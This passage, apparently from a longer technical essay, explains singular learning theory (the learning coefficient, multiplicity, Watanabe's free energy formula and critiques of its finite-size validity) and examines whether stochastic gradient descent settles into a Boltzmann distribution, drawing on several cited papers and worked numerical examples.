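The singular model has about 700 times as much nearly optimal volume. When the tolerance falls by another factor of 100, the regular model's volume also falls by a factor of 100, but the singular model's falls by a factor of only about 7. The formulas give $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$ for the sum, and $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$ for the product.

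The logarithm comes from the origin, where the two axes cross. Far from the origin, the region beside each axis is a strip with width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, which on its own would give $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=1$. The crossing has the same $\lambda$ but a higher $m$, so its share of the volume grows slowly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The square where both weights are below 0.1 holds 18% of the nearly optimal volume at $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and 55% at $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) also warns that a toy model with $m=2$ approaches its limit only logarithmically.

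### Calculating λ and m

Two rules cover many simple cases. The first is for a loss that splits into independent blocks of weights, $K(u,v)=K_1(u)+K_2(v)$. The learning coefficients of the blocks add, and so do the multiplicities, less one for each extra block:

$$\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\qquad m=m_1+m_2-1.$$

The second is for the squared product of $k$ weights, $K=w_1^2w_2^2\cdots w_k^2$, which has $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=k$ however large $k$ is.

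For instance, $K=w_1^2w_2^2+w_3^2w_4^2$ consists of two blocks, each with $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$, so $K$ has $\lambda=1$ and $m=3$. The BIC would use $\lambda=2$ because there are four weights. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of eight squares in ten weights, then $\lambda=4$, and the two weights that do not affect the loss add nothing to $\lambda$.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves general versions of both rules. They use the integral

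$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^{-z}\,\pi(w)\,dw.$$

As $z$ increases from zero, small values of $K$ count for more and more, and the integral first becomes infinite at $z=\lambda$. For the squared product of $k$ weights uniform between 0 and 1, it factorises into

$$\zeta(z)=\left(\int_0^1w^{-2z}\,dw\right)^k=\frac{1}{(1-2z)^k}.$$

This blows up at $z=\frac12$, and the power $k$ is the multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

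A change of coordinates can turn a loss that is not a product into one. In the half of the unit square where $w_2\le w_1$, set $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$. Then $w_1^2+w_2^2=u^2(1+v^2)$, where the second factor lies between 1 and 2, and the area element becomes $u\,du\,dv$. The integral behaves like $\int u^{1-2z}\,du$, which diverges at $z=1$, in agreement with the disc. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point). These coordinates are hard to find for a large network, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling.

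### Watanabe's theorem

Write $L_n(w)$ for the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Watanabe's formula for the free energy is

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The last term is a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. For a regular model, the formula reduces to the BIC.

The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the weights lie in a closed, bounded region, and that the prior is smooth and positive. In Levine's version, some setting of the weights must reproduce the true distribution exactly. The log-ratio of the true probability to the model's must be an analytic function of the weights. ReLU networks can fail to meet this condition because a ReLU has a corner at zero. Near the best weights, the mean square of this log-ratio must also be at most a constant times its mean, $K(w)$.

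To see where the $\log n$ comes from, ignore sampling noise for a moment and replace $L_n$ by $L$. The part of the partition function due to excess loss is then

$$Z_n=\int\pi(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,dV(t).$$

The second integral groups the weights by their excess loss $t$. The factor $e^{-nt}$ is close to 1 when $t$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible when $t$ is well above it, so $Z_n$ is roughly the volume with excess loss below $1/n$. By the volume law,

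$$Z_n\approx C\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1},$$

and minus its logarithm is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. This argument also proves the addition rule. If $K$ is a sum over separate blocks, $e^{-nK}$ is a product, and the free energies of the blocks add.

Without the condition on the mean square, sampling noise could grow with $n$ and exceed the $\log n$ term. A setting's total excess loss on the training set is a sum of $n$ log-ratios. At a setting with $K=1/n$, this sum has mean 1, and the condition keeps its variance below a fixed constant, so the noise stays in the $O_p(1)$ term.

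The theorem doesn't give a numerical bound for the $O_p(1)$ term. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that this term gives no explicit control at a finite sample size, so it develops a non-asymptotic version of the theory.

### Competition between regions

The formula also applies to a small neighbourhood of a single minimum $w^*$, with the loss, $\lambda$ and $m$ of that minimum. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this local form to compare two minima $A$ and $B$. Leaving out the smaller terms, the log of the posterior odds is

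$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\approx n\left(L_B-L_A\right)+\left(\lambda_B-\lambda_A\right)\log n.$$

Suppose $A$ has loss 0.10 and $\lambda=5$, while $B$ has loss 0.08 and $\lambda=20$. Their free energies are approximately:

| Examples | $A$: $0.10n+5\log n$ | $B$: $0.08n+20\log n$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 218.2 |
| 6,600 | 704.0 | 703.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 984.2 |

With 1,000 examples, the odds in favour of the less accurate region are about $10^{36}$ to 1. Above about 6,600 examples the odds favour the more accurate region, and at 10,000 they are about $10^{27}$ to 1. The odds shift from 100 to 1 for $A$ to 100 to 1 for $B$ over only about 520 examples.

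The point at which the switch happens is less certain than this suggests. Near that point, each example changes the log-odds by only 0.018, so a difference of 10 between the constant terms would move the switch by about 560 examples. Chance differences between training sets would also move it, because the theorem uses the loss on the actual training data.

As data increases, the posterior of a regular model narrows around one setting of the weights, while that of a singular model can also move from one kind of solution to another, which researchers in the field call a Bayesian phase transition. The trade-off resembles the one Marty and colleagues describe between a model's length and its errors, except that here the penalty on a solution grows with $\log n$, because more data requires the weights to be set more precisely.

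If two regions have exactly the same loss, the odds in favour of the one with lower $\lambda$ grow like a power of $n$. If their $\lambda$ values differ by 1, these odds increase 1,000-fold when the number of examples rises from 1,000 to a million. But any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs a difference in $\lambda$, because the loss term in the free energy grows like $n$ and the $\lambda$ term only like $\log n$.

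The free energy formula describes the posterior as the data set grows. Wang and Murfet call the extension from the posterior to SGD a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### Error on new data

The learning coefficient also enters the error on fresh data. The Gibbs generalisation error is the expected loss, on a new example, of a network whose weights are a random draw from the posterior. Murfet gives Watanabe's formula for it in the discussion under Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*:

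$$G(n)\approx L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n}.$$

Here $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best weights, and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation, which is defined using the variance of each training example's log-likelihood as the weights vary over the posterior. As *Dead Directions* (2026) recounts from Watanabe's work, the expected sum of these variances over all $n$ examples tends to $2\nu$ as $n$ grows. The difference between test error and training error also depends on $\nu$, and for Gibbs draws it is about $2\nu/n$.

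The simplest case is estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. There is one weight, so $\lambda=\frac12$. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian of variance $1/n$ around the sample mean. The log-likelihood of an example at distance $r$ from the sample mean has a posterior variance of about $r^2/n$. The squared distances add up to about $n$, so the variances add up to about 1, and $\nu=\frac12$. The excess error of a random draw is therefore $1/n$. Half of this comes from the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, and half from the distance between the draw and the sample mean.

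Averaging the predictions of all posterior draws removes the second part and leaves $L_0+\lambda/n$. There is a quick way to see why $\lambda$ appears alone. The free energy is the total cost of predicting the examples one after another, each from those before it. The expected loss on the next example is thus the increase in free energy from $n$ to $n+1$ examples, which is $L_0$ plus

$$\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

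### The cost of refining a solution

$\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of nearly correct weights shrinks as the allowed error decreases. This differs from the total volume of weights that compute a function, which earlier parts of the theory of random sampling concern. In his reply to Skalse, Murfet rejects the view that a low $\lambda$ marks a large basin. In the free energy formula for a region, the region's total prior volume affects only the constant term.

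Wang and Murfet define it in these terms:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

Each halving of the excess loss requires $\lambda$ more bits of information about the weights. In the example of two competing regions, ten halvings require 50 bits in the first region and 200 in the second. Making a region a thousand times larger without changing its shape multiplies both volumes in the ratio by a thousand, so $\lambda$ does not change.

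Ordinary flatness also differs from $\lambda$. For a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the loss $K=10^{-6}w^2$ is so flat that the whole interval is nearly optimal at a tolerance of $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. With $K=w^4$, only a tenth of the interval is. But the first loss has $\lambda=\frac12$ and the second has $\lambda=\frac14$, so the second's nearly optimal volume shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls. The two volumes are equal at $\epsilon=10^{-12}$, where both are 0.001, and below that the second is larger.

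Murfet reads the theorem correctly and is right about the limit. But the posterior with $n$ examples resolves differences of about $1/n$, so the second loss in this example prevails only after roughly a trillion examples, and the constant term determines the outcome until then.

In a large network the constant can be very large. Suppose two regions have the same loss and one is twice as wide as the other in each of 1,000 directions. The wider region's volume is $2^{1000}$ times greater, which lowers its free energy by 693. With a million examples, $\log n$ is only 13.8, so the narrower region's $\lambda$ must be lower by about 50 for the two free energies to be equal. If its $\lambda$ is lower by only 10, they become equal at about $10^{30}$ examples.

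### Many weights and approximate singularities

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob bases a general objection on such finite-size effects. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts that the theorem is true and that a Bayesian model of learning is useful, but doubts that real networks are ever in the regime the theorem describes. The theorem fixes the number of weights and lets $n$ go to infinity, whereas real networks have enormous numbers of weights. He argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of weights.

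His second point is that the theorem needs an exact singularity. Almost any small imperfection in how the network represents the true function destroys a singularity, unless it comes from a redundancy built into the architecture. For example, adding $10^{-6}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ leaves the origin as the only minimum. The loss curves upwards there in every direction, so $\lambda$ rises from $\frac12$ to 1. But the volume at $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ is still about 0.056, and the rate at which it shrinks stays closer to $\frac12$ than to 1 until $\epsilon$ falls to about $10^{-11}$.

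In this example, the exact $\lambda$ is useless at any realistic sample size, but the $\lambda$ of a slightly wrong, idealised loss works well. One might hope that the same is true of networks. Vaintrob asks whether some idealised singular loss describes a real network over the range of $n$ that matters, which cannot be determined from the theorem alone.

He tests the idea on matrix factorization, where a learner must find two matrices whose product is a given target. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values, which are unrelated to singular models. If a singular value is zero, the matrix flattens that direction completely. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

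A rank-one version shows when the idealisation works. The target is a 100-by-100 matrix whose only nonzero singular value is $s$. The learner multiplies a column $u$ by a row $v$, each with 100 weights, and $K$ is the sum of the squared errors in the entries.

If $s=0$, then $K=\|u\|^2\|v\|^2$. Each factor is a sum of 100 squares, so it has $\lambda=50$. For a product of functions of separate weights, Lin's rule takes the smaller $\lambda$ and adds the multiplicities if the two are equal, so $K$ has $\lambda=50$ and $m=2$. If $s$ is not zero, the only way to change the weights while keeping $K$ at zero is to scale $u$ and $v$ by inverse factors. $K$ then behaves like a sum of 199 squares, so $\lambda=99.5$.

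Now let $s=0.01$. Strictly speaking, $\lambda=99.5$. But treating the target as zero gives an excess loss of only $s^2=0.0001$, while draws from a posterior with $\lambda=50$ have an excess loss of about $50/n$ or more, so the small singular value starts to matter only at around 500,000 examples. Well below that number, the idealised model with $\lambda=50$ is the better approximation. With a single weight in each factor instead of 100, this threshold would be about 5,000 examples, so it depends on the number of weights as well as the size of $s$.

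For this to work with many singular values, there must be a wide gap between the large ones and those we treat as zero. Vaintrob notes that most singular values of the weight matrices in trained networks roughly follow a power law, $s_i=i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. Take $\alpha=0.5$ and 1,000 singular values. The hundredth is 0.1 and the next is 0.0995. If we keep the first hundred and set the rest to zero, we discard 31% of the sum of squares. No number of examples is enough to resolve the hundredth direction but too few to resolve the next. As $n$ grows, further directions become resolvable one after another, so the coefficient of $\log n$ keeps changing instead of settling at one $\lambda$.

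Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction fails here even to first order, and that it also gets the power law in the free energy wrong. He leaves out most of the calculation, so we have only his word for those stronger claims, though it is easy to check that there is no gap. He grants that these failures might not count against the theory if the largest singular values, which do not follow the power law, matter most, or if factoring a matrix is a poor model of learning in general. His other example, modular addition, involves a nonlinear network.

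The matrix problem has a practical counterpart in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large networks. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 16,000 weights instead of a million. Inserting any invertible 8-by-8 matrix and its inverse between $B$ and $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so 64 directions are redundant. If the correct update has rank exactly 8, then $\lambda=(16{,}000-64)/2=7{,}968$, provided that every relevant change to the matrix is detectable from the data.

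Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show that this proviso can fail. They linearize the network around its pretrained weights and find that the frozen layers determine which changes affect the output. When some relevant changes have no effect, $\lambda$ differs from the textbook value for matrix factorization, and the region that dominates in the limit need not contain the true update. The asymptotic formula also implies that the average loss of posterior draws rises linearly with the posterior temperature. For finite $n$ this relationship can curve, especially in deep models, so they fit a quadratic in their experiments.

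Before Vaintrob's essay appeared, Murfet had answered a similar doubt from Skalse, whose *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objected to the theory's reliance on infinite data. Murfet replied that theory alone cannot show whether asymptotic results hold in practice, and that experiments are needed to determine this. He reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in a toy model, but left open whether it helps with large language models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly states that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models.

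Vaintrob agrees that worst-case estimates are often far too pessimistic, so the dispute is mostly about what to assume before anyone has checked. Success in a toy model with few weights does little to answer him, because his argument is about models with many. A better test would measure the free energy of a larger network at several sample sizes, subtract $nL_n$, and check whether the remainder increases linearly with $\log n$. If it doesn't, no single $\lambda$ describes the network over that range. One could still compare regions, because a region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$ at every sample size, but one would have to measure each free energy instead of calculating it from $\lambda$.

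## Does stochastic gradient descent reach a Boltzmann distribution?

The free energy formula applies to training, as well as to the Bayesian posterior, only if SGD visits each region of weight space about as often as a Boltzmann distribution would. Gradient descent does this if we add the right kind of noise. The noise in ordinary SGD acts in few directions, varies across weight space, and can vanish once the network fits every example. The Boltzmann assumption is therefore weakest for networks that can fit all their data, which are the networks these theories are meant to explain.

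### Gradient descent with ideal noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with fresh random noise at every step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss and $\xi_t$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Imagine many independent runs, and let $\rho(w)$ be their density. If the steps are small, the density follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

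$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot J,\qquad J=-\rho\nabla L-T\nabla\rho,$$

where one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps. The current $J$ is the net flow of runs through a point. Its first term carries runs downhill, and its second carries them from crowded places to emptier ones. If the two terms cancel everywhere, the density stays constant. In that case $\nabla\ln\rho=-\nabla L/T$, and so

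$$\rho(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/T}.$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy. As the runs approach this distribution, their free energy, $\mathbb{E}[L]-TS$, falls steadily to its minimum.

With larger steps the result is only approximate. For a single weight with loss $\frac12hw^2$, the Boltzmann variance is $T/h$, but the update above settles at $T/(h(1-\eta h/2))$, which is about 5% too large when $\eta h=0.1$. The integral of $e^{-L/T}$ over all weights must also be finite. If the best solutions form a valley that extends to infinity, the runs keep wandering outwards unless something such as a penalty on large weights holds them back.

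### The temperature of SGD

In SGD, the noise comes from the random choice of examples. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The average gradient over a batch of $b$ examples then differs from the full gradient by an error with covariance $C/b$, and a step of SGD has noise with covariance $\eta^2C/b$. A Langevin step has noise of variance $2\eta T$ in every direction. If $C$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, the two agree when

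$$T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2b}.$$

Doubling the learning rate should therefore have the same effect as halving the batch size. In the earlier odd-or-even experiment, raising both by the same factor left the common labellings nearly unchanged. However, those runs used Adam and stopped soon after they fitted the data, so they did not meet the theory's conditions.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the distribution near a single minimum. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that satisfies

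$$\Sigma H+H\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{b}\,C.$$

In a linear regression on data about wine quality, the measured covariance of the weights closely matched this prediction.

On this scale, the Bayesian posterior for $n$ examples has temperature $1/n$, and Mandt and colleagues derived the learning rate that brings SGD's distribution closest to it. For $d$ weights, this rate is

$$\eta^*=\frac{2b}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}C}.$$

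Since $\operatorname{Tr}C/d$ is the average noise variance per weight, this choice sets the average temperature of SGD to $1/n$. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a noise variance of 1, the learning rate is 0.004. Raising it to 0.1 makes the temperature $T=0.0005$, which is 25 times the posterior's $0.00002$.

Such a gap can change which solution is more probable. At $T=0.0005$, a Langevin sampler gives loss and entropy the same relative weight as a posterior with 2,000 examples. In the earlier example of two competing minima, the less accurate one, which had the lower $\lambda$, was more probable up to about 6,600 examples. With 50,000 examples, the posterior would therefore favour the more accurate minimum, while the sampler would favour the less accurate one. Adding data lowers the posterior's temperature but doesn't change the temperature of SGD.

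Even at the right temperature, SGD's distribution can differ in shape from a Boltzmann distribution. Suppose the noise is proportional to the curvature, $C=cH$, which is roughly true for a log-likelihood loss near the minimum of a well-fitting model. The equation for $\Sigma$ then gives the same variance, $\eta c/2b$, in every direction. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 100, a Boltzmann distribution has 100 times as much variance along the first direction as along the second, while SGD has the same variance along both.

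Mandt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of $C^{-1}$ recovers the exact posterior. However, for a network with a million weights, $C$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes less computation and works by adding artificial Gaussian noise to the SGD step. As the learning rate goes to zero, the artificial noise outweighs the batch noise and the distribution approaches the posterior. At any fixed learning rate, the distribution is somewhat broader than the posterior.

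### Uneven noise and persistent currents

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured $C$ for small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise pushed the weights in relatively few directions. The spectrum of $C$ hardly changed during training.

When the noise depends on position, it affects the distribution even if the loss is constant. Suppose the weights can move along a flat valley, and the noise variance is four times as large in the left half as in the right. A Boltzmann distribution would give the two halves equal probability, but SGD spends four times as long in the right half because it leaves the left half more quickly.

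Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating. This happens, for example, on a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 3 in the other, when the noise is equally strong in both directions but has a correlation of 0.5 between them. The density still settles to a fixed shape, but the downhill flow and the spreading from noise don't cancel at every point. Probability then circulates around the minimum in ellipses, about once every 13 units of time, or 1,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Physicists call this state stationary but out of equilibrium, because the density is constant while probability keeps moving.

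Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary density of SGD as $e^{-\Phi/T}$, with $T=\eta/2b$ and the strength of the noise absorbed into $\Phi$. They prove that SGD minimises the free energy $\mathbb{E}[\Phi]-TS$, and that $\Phi$ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In real networks it is not, so the most probable weights are not the minima of the loss. But we can write any positive density as $e^{-\Phi/T}$, and under any Fokker–Planck equation the density moves steadily closer to the stationary one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. We can therefore predict little from the theorem unless we can calculate $\Phi$ without first finding the distribution.

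They also argue that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops. This assumes that the circulating part of the force has zero divergence, meaning that it neither concentrates nor disperses probability. In two dimensions, such a force typically drives the weights around closed curves, but in higher dimensions the paths need not close.

The evidence for loops comes from a small network trained on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs, with its weights recorded after each epoch. The changes in the weights contained slow oscillations, and the weights remained correlated over very long times, unlike in Brownian motion. These results rule out simple Brownian motion around a minimum, but they don't establish loops, because a slow drift that had not yet finished would also produce low frequencies and long correlations.

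### How long equilibrium takes

A sampler that eventually reaches the right distribution may still be far from it when training stops. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. At temperature $T$, a barrier of height $\Delta L$ multiplies the escape time by about $e^{\Delta L/T}$. With $T=0.0005$ and a barrier of 0.01, this factor is $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million.

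Training can then reach equilibrium within one basin but not across basins. The probability of ending in a particular basin depends on the starting weights and the early path, and may differ from the probability implied by the basin's free energy. Large networks often have low-loss paths connecting their solutions, so barriers may be less of a problem, but diffusing along those paths can also take very long. Researchers also usually lower the learning rate during training, so the temperature keeps changing.

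### Noise that vanishes when the network fits the data

Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and two examples, with losses $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\frac12(w+1)^2$. No value of $w$ fits both. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, SGD moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards 1 or −1, so $w$ keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

Now let the losses be $\frac12w^2$ and $\frac32w^2$, so that $w=0$ fits both examples. Each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9 or 0.7. After 100 steps, 50 on each example, $w$ has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{10}$, and so has the noise. SGD converges to a single point, as if at zero temperature, although the learning rate and batch size have not changed.

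Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, looked for this difference in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared a narrow "underparameterised" network that could not fit all the training images with a wide "overparameterised" one that could. Both networks were scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number did not change the output. The researchers kept the weight vector at length 1 and trained at many fixed learning rates for 1.6 million steps, or about 4,100 passes through the data.

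To estimate entropy, they took 1,000 snapshots of the weights from a stretch of training and connected each snapshot to its 50 nearest neighbours. Longer connections mean that the weights are more spread out. If $\ell$ is the total length of the connections, $N$ the number of snapshots and $d$ the number of weights, the estimate is

$$S=d\ln \ell-(d-1)\ln N,$$

up to a constant. An accurate estimate would need a number of snapshots that grows exponentially with $d$, so the researchers assume only that theirs rises and falls with the true entropy.

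They defined temperature as $T=dU/dS$, where $U$ is the average training loss and $S$ is the entropy. For example, if raising the learning rate slightly increases the loss by 0.02 and the entropy by 40, the temperature is 0.0005. At this temperature, the free energy $U-TS$ is lower at the original learning rate than at the other learning rates.

In the narrow network, loss and entropy levelled off during training, at higher values for larger learning rates. The temperature also increased with the learning rate. The researchers excluded the largest learning rates, at which the weights moved almost at random over the whole sphere, and the smallest, at which loss and entropy had not settled after 1.6 million steps. The wide network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature, which the researchers calculated in this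 case from the changes in loss and entropy over time, fell towards zero.

These results show that the wide network stops behaving like a system at a fixed positive temperature when the learning rate is low. They are weaker evidence that SGD has a Boltzmann distribution in the other cases. The test succeeds whenever loss rises with entropy at an increasing rate, which can also happen with other distributions. For example, if the noise is proportional to the curvature, the variance $v$ of each weight is proportional to the learning rate. The loss then grows in proportion to $v$ and the entropy in proportion to $\ln v$, so the measured temperature rises with the learning rate even though the distribution is not Boltzmann. A stricter test would check whether, within a single run, weights become exponentially rarer as their loss increases, at the predicted rate.

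The noise may not vanish completely in the wide network. As training approaches a solution that fits every example exactly, the batch gradients should shrink at the same rate as the full gradient. In this network they shrank more slowly, roughly as the full gradient to the power 0.78. With fewer training images, the exponent rose towards 1. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the network was not sufficiently overparameterised for the full data set, and that much longer training would be needed to see whether some noise remains.

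### Weights as an ideal gas

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the length of the weights that feed into them. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) studies how such weights behave under ordinary SGD with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction $\eta\kappa$ at each step.

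Let $r$ be the length of the weight vector. Changing $r$ does not change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras's theorem each gradient step makes the vector longer. The gradient also gets weaker as $r$ grows. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per direction on a sphere of radius 1, it increases $r^2$ by about $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ per step, while weight decay reduces $r^2$ by about $2\eta\kappa r^2$. The two effects balance when

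$$r^4=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\kappa}.$$

If the noise is equally strong in all directions along the sphere, the direction of the weights has a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $T=\eta\sigma^2/2r^2$. The researchers treat weight decay as a pressure, $p=\kappa$, because it compresses the weights, and define a volume $V=r^2/2$. With $R=(d-1)/2$, the balance then becomes the ideal gas law:

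$$pV=RT.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $1/b$, substituting the stable length into $T$ now gives a temperature proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\kappa/b}$. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore only doubles the temperature, because the weights also grow longer and each step turns them through a smaller angle.

A simulation with ideal noise in three dimensions agreed with the theory. For real networks the noise is uneven, so the energy is again an unknown potential instead of the loss. Researchers have an explicit formula for it only in special cases such as linear regression. The theory also assumes the total noise is the same everywhere on the sphere. In a small ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps, the measured noise varied with the training settings. The weight vector was also longer than predicted when the learning rate and weight decay were large.

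The main thermodynamic test on this network was a Maxwell relation, an equation that connects changes in entropy with changes in the settings:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\ln\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\ln\kappa}=\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

After smoothing the noisy entropy estimates, the researchers found that the two sides agreed to within about 3%.

However, SGD satisfies this relation almost automatically. If we multiply the learning rate by $c^2$, divide the weight decay by $c^2$ and multiply the starting weights by $c$, a scale-invariant network follows exactly the same path with all its weights multiplied by $c$. Its entropy then rises by about $d\ln c$, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the Maxwell relation follows apart from a difference of one in $d$. The agreement shows that the entropy estimates are consistent, but it is not evidence for a Boltzmann distribution. The tests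 that involve the energy directly would be more informative, but they require the potential, which is unknown.

### Diffusion through a porous medium

If SGD stays close to the best solutions, the shape of the region around them should affect how it moves. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, like water seeping through soil. The low-loss regions are the pores, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how their volume changes with scale.

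In ordinary diffusion, moving ten times as far takes 100 times as long. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found slower movement late in training. For a small language model trained on simple stories, moving ten times as far would take about 1,000 times as long. They describe distance travelled as $t^{1/q}$, where $t$ is time and $q=2\lambda/d_s$. The number $d_s$ is the spectral dimension, which measures how quickly a diffusing particle reaches new places. At a chosen length scale $\xi$, the effective diffusion coefficient is then

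$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

Within a region where $D_\xi$ is constant, the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-\gamma L/D_\xi}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the downhill pull. This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $D_\xi/\gamma$. It resembles a tempered posterior, which is the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature. The temperature depends on $\lambda$ and $d_s$, so Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the difference from the posterior as a correction for how accessible each region is to SGD.

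The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate stationary state. It also replaces the uneven noise with a single number. The proof for this step does not resolve the objection about uneven noise, because the noise matrix gets close to a multiple of the identity only by shrinking towards zero as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. A matrix with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0 is within 0.01 of a multiple of the identity, yet its noise acts in only one direction.

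The experiments on movement do not test the role of $\lambda$ well either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ by measuring the exponent of the movement and multiplying it by $2\lambda$. Their prediction that $d_s$ is at most $\lambda$ is then equivalent to predicting that movement is no faster than ordinary diffusion. In a fine-tuned ResNet-18, the fit was nearly perfect, but the weights had almost stopped moving. The exponent was 0.004, so doubling the time increased the distance by only 0.3%.

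To compare SGD directly with the posterior, they trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and used SGLD to approximate each cluster's share of the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster much more than the approximate posterior did, and after the correction the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose $\xi$ by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD results, and they started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and $\lambda$. The choice of $\xi$ can even reverse the effect of $\lambda$, since a larger $\lambda$ raises the temperature at $\xi = 0.5$, the value they used, but lowers it when $\xi$ is above 1.

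### Langevin dynamics on a singular set

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how ideal noise moves the weights along a set of zero-loss solutions as the temperature goes to zero. The noise is equally strong in all directions, and the loss can be any non-negative analytic function.

The earlier loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, whose perfect solutions form two crossing axes, shows the mechanism. Suppose the weights start on the axis where $w_2=0$. Noise keeps $w_2$ slightly away from zero, so the gradient with respect to $w_1$, which is $2w_1w_2^2$, pushes $w_1$ towards the origin. At temperature $T$, the average of $w_2^2$ is about $T/(2w_1^2)$, so the average push is about $T/w_1$, which is ten times as strong at $w_1=0.1$ as at $w_1=1$. In the limit of zero temperature, the weights drift to the crossing on a time scale that grows as $1/T$, and stay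 there.

For the loss $w_1^4w_2^2$, the axis $w_1=0$ has $\lambda=\frac14$, and the axis $w_2=0$ has $\lambda=\frac12$ except at the origin. Weights that start on the axis $w_2=0$ move to the origin, switch to the axis $w_1=0$ and stay there. In both examples, the noise drives the weights towards points where nearly optimal solutions fill more volume, although every point on the axes has the same loss.

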